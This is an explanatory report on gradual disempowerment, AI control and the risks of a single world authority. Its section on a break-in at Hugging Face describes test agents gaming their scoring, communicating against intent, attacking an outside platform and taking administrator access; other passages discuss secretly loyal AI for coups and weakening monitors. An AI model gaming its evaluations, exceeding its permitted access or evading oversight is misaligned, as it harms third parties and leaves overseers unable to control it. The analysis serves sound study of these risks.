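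Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, but they give no probability. In 2024 Andrew Critch, a researcher they quote, gave his personal judgement that the chance was 50 per cent, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. Lost influence could lead to extinction only if AI businesses took resources that people need to live and every government failed to prevent it.

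### What people ask an AI to decide for them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The researchers used Clio, a tool that lets AI classify conversations and summarise groups of them without researchers reading the originals. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and two had earlier co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

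Researchers who studied conversations with Claude count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation had this potential if it might distort the user's picture of reality, or if the user let Claude make a moral judgement or a decision that depended on personal values.

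Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, which does not count as disempowerment but may make it more likely. Even low rates could affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 80,000 affected conversations weekly.

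The problem was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. The users appeared to send these messages with few or no changes. Some people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and one remarked, "it wasn't me".

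Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, because the mix of users leaving ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters for drift because AI companies use these ratings to train their models. A company that trained its AI to yield to users less often could lose customers to one whose AI made more decisions for them.

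The study is much less informative about institutions, because it covers one company's consumer product and deliberately leaves out most loss of skill. Under its definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite map is not disempowered. A ministry whose staff had forgotten how to write a budget might not be either, as long as the AI's budget matched their values, even though the ministry would find it very hard to take the work back.

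### AI companies that automate their own research

AI companies have gone further than most organisations in giving their work to AI. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development by September, up from under 1 per cent in February. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive people, also notes that Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The rapid rise in the share of work Claude leads is the kind of change that would occur if authority passed to AI without anyone deciding to give it up, though Claude can lead a project without having the final say over it.

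To find out how much difference this makes, staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on the index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

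METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help, since 20 per cent of the additional 0.9 is 0.18. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

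According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, so roughly one change in eight needed no human involvement. The 88 per cent figure would count a person who approves a change after a glance the same as one who rewrites half of it, so it doesn't show how closely people looked or whether they could have done the work themselves.

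The success of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out work with little supervision, depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

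Coming up with new ideas seems harder for AI than routine work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a single comparison, and the models may do better on other problems, but it suggests that in October people still supplied much of the originality.

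These companies have therefore delegated extensively, but probably none has lost the ability to take the work back. Outsiders might not know if one had. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator with unusual access can disagree about whether AI has crossed a line that the company drew in advance, a government with no such line could easily miss the change.

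### An AI minister and a faulty accounting system

Albania is the best-known case of a government giving an AI an official title. The AI, Diella, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped citizens obtain documents on the state's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. A video speech by Diella played in parliament a week later, while opposition members protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

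The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass to Diella step by step, but by the end of 2025 there was no public record of Diella awarding a contract by itself. In December, prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella put under house arrest, accusing them of rigging tenders. The charges did not concern Diella's decisions. Still, whoever builds such a system and writes its criteria can favour a bidder, so replacing the official who signs the contract would not necessarily end corruption.

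Diella had a title before it had any known power, but a gradual drift of authority to AI is more likely to resemble the case of Horizon, an accounting system that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI, and it sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the people who ran local post offices had no access to that evidence. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 of them. Judges and juries had full authority to reject Horizon's figures, but few had any practical way to tell that the figures were wrong.

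Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024, 25 years after Horizon was introduced. People could reverse the error because journalists, lawyers and independent accountants could still investigate it without relying on Horizon. If their own work had depended on the same system, they might never have found the error.

### The silent consensus

People who see drift coming do not always try to stop it. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) returns to the argument of his October lecture that people in the industry accept control by AI because they think it is inevitable. OpenAI published the essay on 18 November as his personal view.

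Ball said he despised the consensus. According to The Harvard Crimson, he blamed it partly on a lack of alternatives, since the industry has thought much harder about new technology than about how institutions should work alongside it. The anonymous developer whom Teslo quotes feared everyone dying more than rule by AI. Anyone who considers only those two outcomes will find rule by AI acceptable.

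It also becomes hard to tell who is responsible. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026), a former White House adviser, observes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both add that they can't stop because of China. Each claim may be sincere, but together they ensure that nobody acts.

A belief in inevitability can make itself true. Suppose that a company would gain 10 if it held back from automating key decisions and its rivals did too, would lose 4 if it held back alone, and would gain nothing by going along with the rest. If *p* is the chance that the others hold back, it should do so when

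10 × *p* − 4 × (1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be above about 29 per cent. If every company puts the chance at 20 per cent, none holds back, and each concludes that it was right. If every company puts it at 40 per cent, they all hold back. This differs from a race in which cheating pays whatever rivals do, because there a change of belief would alter nothing. The AI industry probably contains both kinds of situation, so Ball's attack on the consensus could help in some cases and would be useless in others.

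Ball also argues that adherents of the consensus have misjudged the speed of change. If they had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and far less human control than there is now. This is a fair criticism of those forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because jobs and wages may give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. A healthy labour market in 2026 fits that path and Ball's more hopeful one equally well.

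Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete companies run by people, society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism. Their success would be a useful warning sign, because it would show that human judgement had become a disadvantage that competitors could avoid.

### One centre or many AIs

When authority passes to AI through thousands of separate choices, the most natural result is many AIs, each with authority in its own bank, hospital or ministry. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of world, in which no AI needs to plan a seizure of power or coordinate with the others. Competition between firms and between states drives much of the process, and competition requires more than one party. People could lose control of such a world even if no single AI or institution controlled it.

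Relying on a few suppliers would make the AIs less independent than they look. Suppose ten ministries use ten unrelated AI advisers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is one in a hundred billion billion, but it rises to 1 in 100 if all ten ministries use the same model. For models from different companies, the chance is somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both made a mistake on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

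A flaw shared by many institutions can disrupt them at the same time without putting anyone in charge of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. CrowdStrike had no authority over the airlines and did not intend to ground them. Technicians restored many of the machines by hand. They could do this because enough people still knew how.

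An AI supplier would come closer to being a single centre of decision-making if it could change the advice its customers received and they could not easily leave. A ministry that can switch to a competitor within a week faces little risk, but one that has built its procedures around one model and closed the offices that could judge the model's advice might follow a change without noticing it. Open-weight models offer some protection, because an organisation that runs its own copy can refuse the developer's updates. It would still share any flaw in the model with everyone else who runs it.

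The supplier's executives might not be in charge either. If AI did most of the work of designing and testing the next model, and the company's staff could no longer check it, the company would have lost control without deciding to, as its customers had. Its AI would then shape the advice that all those customers received. Automating AI research therefore matters more than automating work at a bank, where a mistake affects mainly that bank's borrowers.

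On present evidence, drift seems more likely to produce a few families of AI with wide influence than one AI with the final say. Several companies have competitive models, and governments have strong reasons not to depend on a foreign one. That could change if one supplier gained a lead its rivals could not close, or if AIs from different suppliers began to settle matters among themselves in ways people could not follow.

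## Whether one government or company can control advanced AI

A government or company that tried to control every family of AI, instead of letting several of them gradually gain authority, would face two separate problems. It would have to make its own AI follow orders, and it would need some control over the AI that everyone else built or downloaded. It could solve either problem without solving the other. For example, a laboratory with a perfectly obedient AI could still have twenty rivals.

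### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that people can never fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control:

- **Explicit:** The car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit:** The car stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
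- **Aligned:** The car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- **Delegated:** The car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Each step down the list leaves more to the car's judgement and gives the passenger less say. Delegated control is closer to a handover than to delegation, because the AI is in charge and the passenger has no stated way to overrule it.

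Yampolskiy concludes that safety and human control conflict. An AI that obeys every order is dangerous, because people give contradictory and malicious orders. An AI that protects people from such orders has to decide which ones to ignore, and then people are no longer in control. For example, an obedient AI would launch the missiles in *AI 2040* if a president who had gone mad ordered it to, but an AI that could refuse that order could also refuse a sane president's.

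One reply is that people can often gain a lot of safety by giving up a little control. Many new cars brake by themselves when the driver is about to hit something, and few drivers feel that the car has taken over. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make AI safer, but thinks partial safety is not enough when a single failure could end humanity. He chose to study the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so his argument shows much less about weaker systems, including today's.

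Yampolskiy also pointed out that nobody had proved the control problem solvable, though nobody had proved it unsolvable either, and he quotes several people who were more hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is very pessimistic about AI in practice, observed that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so one working design would refute it. Tobias Baumann put the chance that advanced AI would be aligned with its operators' goals at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after allowing for other people's doubts. One of his reasons was that developers can choose an AI's goals, whereas employers have to hire people who already have their own. Stuart Russell expected commercial pressure to help, because if a household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, nobody would buy household robots. But that pressure works best on faults that customers can see,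 and it would do little about an AI that behaved well until it no longer had to.

Six years later, developers of the most advanced AI still had no solution. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. These statements fit Yampolskiy's view, but they would also be true if researchers were ten years from solving a hard problem.

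### Orders that pass through five links

Even an AI that people could control would get its orders through a chain of other people and machines. Suppose that a president wants an AI to protect hospitals from cyberattacks without reading patients' records. Officials have to write the order down accurately, and engineers have to train the AI to follow it. The AI has to interpret the order correctly in each case and then act on that interpretation. Finally, the president has to receive a true account of what the AI did. If each of these five links holds 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is

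0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904,

or about 90 per cent. Roughly one order in ten goes wrong somewhere, although every link looks excellent by itself. To make the whole chain hold 99 per cent of the time, each link would have to hold about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The links might not fail independently, but that changes the result only moderately. The chain would hold 98 per cent of the time if all the links always failed at the same time, and exactly 90 per cent of the time if no two ever did.

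Human governments have long chains of command too. Harry Truman predicted that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the president's office giving orders and that nothing would happen. Most such failures do little harm, because someone notices and repeats the order. An AI might make them rarer by replacing several layers of officials, but an AI that misread an order could repeat the mistake everywhere. Accurate reports back to the president matter most, because a president who is falsely told that an order was carried out has no reason to repeat it.

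### The break-in at Hugging Face

For part of the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not have an accurate picture of what its own AI was doing. In July, the company was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

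Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring system would check their methods. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scoring did not check their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

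Clearer orders would probably not have prevented the attack. The instructions said which route to a solution the agents could use, and some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. The agents also gave each other assignments. One agent became a coordinator, although no person had put it in charge, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of these assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

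According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again.

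The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and OpenAI made the connection a day later. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

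The incident is weaker evidence about products on sale than about research inside a laboratory. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests, and about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. METR thinks the usual safeguards would probably have blocked many of their actions. OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests and isolating the research model. But it had lost control for more than a week without knowing it, even though the agents left behind more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents that hid their activity more carefully might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

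The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### How far behind everyone else is

A party with complete control over its own AI would still have to deal with everyone else's. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that nobody can control all AI everywhere. Someone could take a safe AI, remove its safeguards and distribute so many copies that nobody could recall them, or build a dangerous AI independently and distribute that. This could happen if nobody intervened, but the argument does not show that police could never stop the person in time, or that the released AI could do much damage to well-defended targets.

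Developers already release capable open-weight models, and nobody can reverse a release. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can remove the guardrails from such models. How much power these releases give the public depends on how good the models are.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with publicly available closed models on an index of many tests. The best open-weight model on 3 December was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were about two to six months behind on the day they came out, so the gap has neither closed nor grown steadily. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in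 early 2026 on its own index.

The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI used different tests in the summer and found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

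A company that withheld a dangerous ability from the public would therefore have perhaps half a year before other people could download a model with a similar ability. That model would still be powerful. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser by itself in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each.

These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Outsiders mostly lack the information about those unreleased models that they would need to estimate whether one company could take control of the world.

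### What export rules can hold back

Governments can try to widen the gap by restricting chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had used data centres abroad to use Nvidia chips without importing them.

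The United States starts from a strong position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But many companies split the American share, and the Chinese figure leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The rule could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If each new open-weight model arrived two months behind the leaders and then fell further behind until the next one replaced it, a release every six months would keep the gap between two and eight months, with an average of five.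 Releasing every twelve months instead would let the gap grow to fourteen months and raise the average to eight.

On these assumptions, the rule would add about three months to the average gap. It could add more if a shortage of chips also made each new model worse, or less if another developer released a good model in between. A three-month delay would help someone who needed time to repair hospital computers, but it would not give the United States control of Chinese AI.

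China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Strict enforcement could still reduce the supply of new open-weight models, since China produces the best ones.

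Chip controls are much less effective on models that already exist. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. The chip shortage limited Moonshot's service, but it was also a reason to publish the model's weights, which would allow other organisations to run and modify the model on their own machines.

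### How one party could pull ahead for good

A three-month lead would become permanent only if the follower could no longer catch up. As long as both advance at the same speed, the follower reaches the leader's current position in three months, and the gap stays the same.

Recursive self-improvement could widen the lead by speeding up the leader's research. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its AI doubles the speed of its research, while the follower's research does not speed up. After a year, the leader has done two years' work and the follower one, so the follower needs another 15 months to reach the leader's current position. But if the follower's own AI brings the same doubling three months after the leader's did, the follower stays three months behind. Those three months now contain twice as much progress, which could matter greatly in a war, but the follower can still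 compete.

A leader can therefore keep its lead permanently only if rivals can't match its speed-up, or if it uses its head start to stop them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show that either condition has been met, since other companies could make similar gains. An AI that repeatedly sped up its own improvement would be more dangerous, because even a short delay could leave rivals far behind.

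Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) identifies three things that would determine how far the first project could pull ahead: how fast its AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outsiders. No laboratory is close to independent today, since even the richest need land, electricity, permits, and chips from factories that rely on suppliers in several countries. Any of these suppliers could slow the leader down, unless its AI could already replace them or persuade them to cooperate.

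Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely type of project to become a world government, because its own government could take it over. A government project would face fewer threats at home, but other countries could still threaten it with war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until it gave them a copy of the AI. A coalition of governments that controlled the whole chip supply would be harder to stop. Forethought also warns that countries outside the project might steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack, because they feared being dominated permanently. These reactions could stop the project from pulling ahead.

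A project that wanted to outrun everyone would have to let AI do the research at a speed people couldn't follow, which would make the project's own AI harder to control. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pointed out that an AI that builds a more powerful AI faces the same control problem as its makers did. If each generation had a 98 per cent chance of passing on the project's aims faithfully, the chance that they survived twenty generations would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The chance would be higher if AI got better at this with each generation, but the people relying on that improvement would be less and less able to check it.

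A leader with no serious rivals could go slowly and test each generation of AI carefully. The international deal in *AI 2040* is meant to bring the same benefit by slowing everyone together. But a single party has to secure that lead before it can slow down.

### Authority that its holder cannot use

People who think that only a central authority can prevent a catastrophe often want that authority to be a human institution, such as an international agency. A treaty could let the agency inspect and close any data centre, but it could not give the agency's staff the ability to understand what they found there.

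METR's investigators faced this problem on a small scale. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of what OpenAI's agents had done, too much to read in the time available. They left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

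An agency with authority over the whole world's AI would have far more to read, and its officials would mostly see what their AI selected for them. If the AI reported that a laboratory in another country was building a weapon, they might have to decide within hours whether to shut it down. They could refuse, but they would have little basis for doing so, and a wrong refusal might be disastrous. Officials who always approved the AI's recommendations would have only formal authority, as the British monarch does when approving bills. This would avoid some of the dangers of officials misusing their power, but only because the AI would exercise that power instead.

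The agency could reduce this danger by giving its AI narrow instructions and taking time to check its work. But if rivals had AI nearly as good, the agency would be under pressure to let its own AI act faster and use more judgement. Trying to control everyone else's AI would then push the agency from what Yampolskiy calls explicit control of its own AI towards delegated control.

Giving authority to a human institution is therefore safer than giving it to an AI only if the institution can overrule its own AI when the two disagree. If it can't, the AI will make people's decisions, even though people judged only the officials who were supposed to control it.

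## Why a single centre may be more dangerous than rogue AI

A human institution with the final say over the world would be a single centre even if it could always overrule its own AI. Several writers fear such a centre about as much as, or more than, rogue AI, meaning an unfriendly AI that takes power against people's will. They do not all make the same comparison.

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, said in a 2023 talk that perhaps people should fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon" (quoted in The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?*). In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) makes the milder claim that oligarchy or tyranny built on AI may not be much better than "AI Armageddon".

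Bryan Caplan, another economist, warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting the world might turn out to be the greater threat. The passage, which he reposted on Econlib (2008), comes from "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

A full comparison multiplies the chance of each outcome by the harm it would do. If human extinction counts as a loss of 1, and rogue AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing it this century, the expected loss from rogue AI is 0.10. If a single centre has a 20 per cent chance of forming and going permanently wrong, at a loss of 0.6, its expected loss is 0.12. So someone can believe that extinction is worse than tyranny and still regard a single centre as the larger risk.

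Thiel has since developed his argument with his co-author Sam Wolfe. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, their Antichrist is a kindly technocrat who talks about safety and global coordination and uses existential risk to justify sweeping powers. Fortune objects that this exactly describes the people who want to regulate Thiel. That is a good reason to be wary of relying on Thiel, but Caplan made much the same argument years before anyone proposed to regulate advanced AI.

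### No rival to learn from or flee to

Totalitarian governments have mostly been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. In an extract from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was luck or inherent in totalitarianism. Such governments last only if each generation of leaders finds loyal successors. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their loyalty. Alexander Yakovlev, an architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, had spent ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada. A world government would have no freer countries to compete with or learn from.

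Ordinary citizens can also move to rival countries or compare their own lives with those of people there. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built a wall to stop them. Those who stayed could still watch West German television and see how much better their neighbours lived. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". It also expects voters to understand a world government even less well than a national one.

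One of Caplan's readers replied that a would-be world dictator would lack a foreign enemy, which is the usual excuse for emergency powers. This is partly right, but dictators have often found enemies at home. Stalin's included prosperous peasants, engineers and most of his own senior generals.

A central power could let its regions try different schools, taxes or health systems and learn from the results, as federal countries already do. Experimenting with the central power itself would be much harder, because nobody could run a second world government to see whether it did better.

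### One mistake that reaches everywhere

Starting in the late 1950s, drug companies sold thalidomide, a sedative, in 46 countries. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the government, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. A single world regulator would have made one decision for everybody. If it had decided as Kelsey did, thousands of children would have escaped harm, but if it had decided as most countries did, American children would have suffered as well.

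Even if a single centre's decisions are no worse on average, its mistakes affect everyone, and no country is left whose different decisions could reveal them. This matters most when the harm is irreversible, because better decisions later can't restore a civilization that has destroyed itself.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Will World Government Rot?*, calls global governance a "single point of failure" and lists global suicide among the risks. He thinks part of the problem exists already, even without a world government. Officials who deal with medicine, finance, nuclear power or pandemics increasingly belong to one international community, and they are reluctant to depart far from what other countries do.

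Hanson contributes the idea of "rot" to the debate. Large software systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Eventually someone discards the system and writes a new one. Laws accumulate complications in a similar way, and older companies tend to grow more slowly. Yet industries with many competing companies keep innovating, because new companies replace the old ones. A world government would be like an industry with only one company, so if it rotted, there would be no competitor to replace it.

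The best evidence that states rot comes from a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which Hanson later added to his essay. They analysed how long hundreds of premodern states lasted, and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. But many of those states had neighbours who could conquer them once they weakened. A decaying world government might last much longer because it would have no neighbours to conquer it. Hanson presents rot as a question to investigate, and suggests that a simple, modular system of global governance might avoid it.

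### Capture by a small group

Coups can fail because soldiers refuse orders. A coup in Moscow failed this way in August 1991, when elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published a study of how AI could remove this obstacle.

AI could help one person or a small group seize power in three ways. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only the leader. A developer could secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person and sell it to the army, and that AI might pass on its hidden loyalty when it helped build the next one. Or a small group could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy, and use it before anyone else caught up.

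All of this could happen in an ordinary country. But if a clique captured one of today's governments, other countries could shelter exiles, impose sanctions or fight. If it captured a single centre, nobody outside could resist. A centre would also be the most valuable prize in history, so more people would try to capture it. Its surveillance might stop most outsiders, but the people running it would be best placed to carry out a coup.

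Carvalho expects capture to come through the economy. In his scenario, governments are so desperate for growth and so afraid of foreign rivals that they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the security state. They could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to essential AI.

Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He illustrates it with a television episode in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems in return for supreme power. He thinks it is more useful to see the yogurt as the people who will own the AI, though most viewers take it to be the AI itself.

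### Rule that never ends

Rot would at least end a bad world government eventually. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about one that does not rot. He has long advocated "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If it works, it could make very large governments far more competent.

Hanson had hoped that a world futarchy, a government that chooses policies using betting markets, might save civilization from collapse if it had the right long-term goals. But he admits that he had overlooked the most worrying case. If the government's goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. Meanwhile, culture could drift in a harmful direction and the population could shrink comfortably towards extinction. This could happen without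 anyone being cruel, and voters might be satisfied throughout. A superintelligence could pursue a badly chosen goal just as competently without betting markets.

AI could also solve the problem of succession, and Caplan regards this as the main technological danger. An AI ruler would not grow old and could replace itself with an exact copy. In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. They could store the goals in many places and correct any copy that had changed. This would be an argument for a handover if the goals were good, but if they were slightly wrong, people could not wait for a more moderate successor.

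Caplan estimated in 2008 that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are guesses, and Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But on his figures, lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely with one country as with today's number.

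### The arithmetic of one centre and many

Small yearly risks add up over a long reign. Suppose that a single centre has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of failing irreversibly, whether through capture, a disastrous mistake or the wrong aims. It has a 0.995 chance of getting through any one year, so the chance that it fails within *n* years is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

That comes to about 39 per cent within 100 years and 78 per cent within 300. The table shows how much these percentages depend on the yearly figure.

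| Yearly chance of failure | Within 100 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |

A world with many centres avoids this risk, but its members can go to war. If their chance of a ruinous conflict is 1 per cent a year, they do worse than the single centre at 0.5 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent, they do much better. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on the actual rates, and there is little historical evidence about either. There has never been a world government, and the 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 don't show that the risk of war is low. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of such a run would be 44 per cent.

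The two rates also measure different things, since the centre's failures are assumed to be irreversible, while people might recover from a ruinous war. If only one such war in five destroyed civilization for good, a 1 per cent yearly risk of war would mean a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of irreversible destruction, less than half the centre's. On the other hand, a war could also create a single centre, if it left one victor strong enough to rule everyone.

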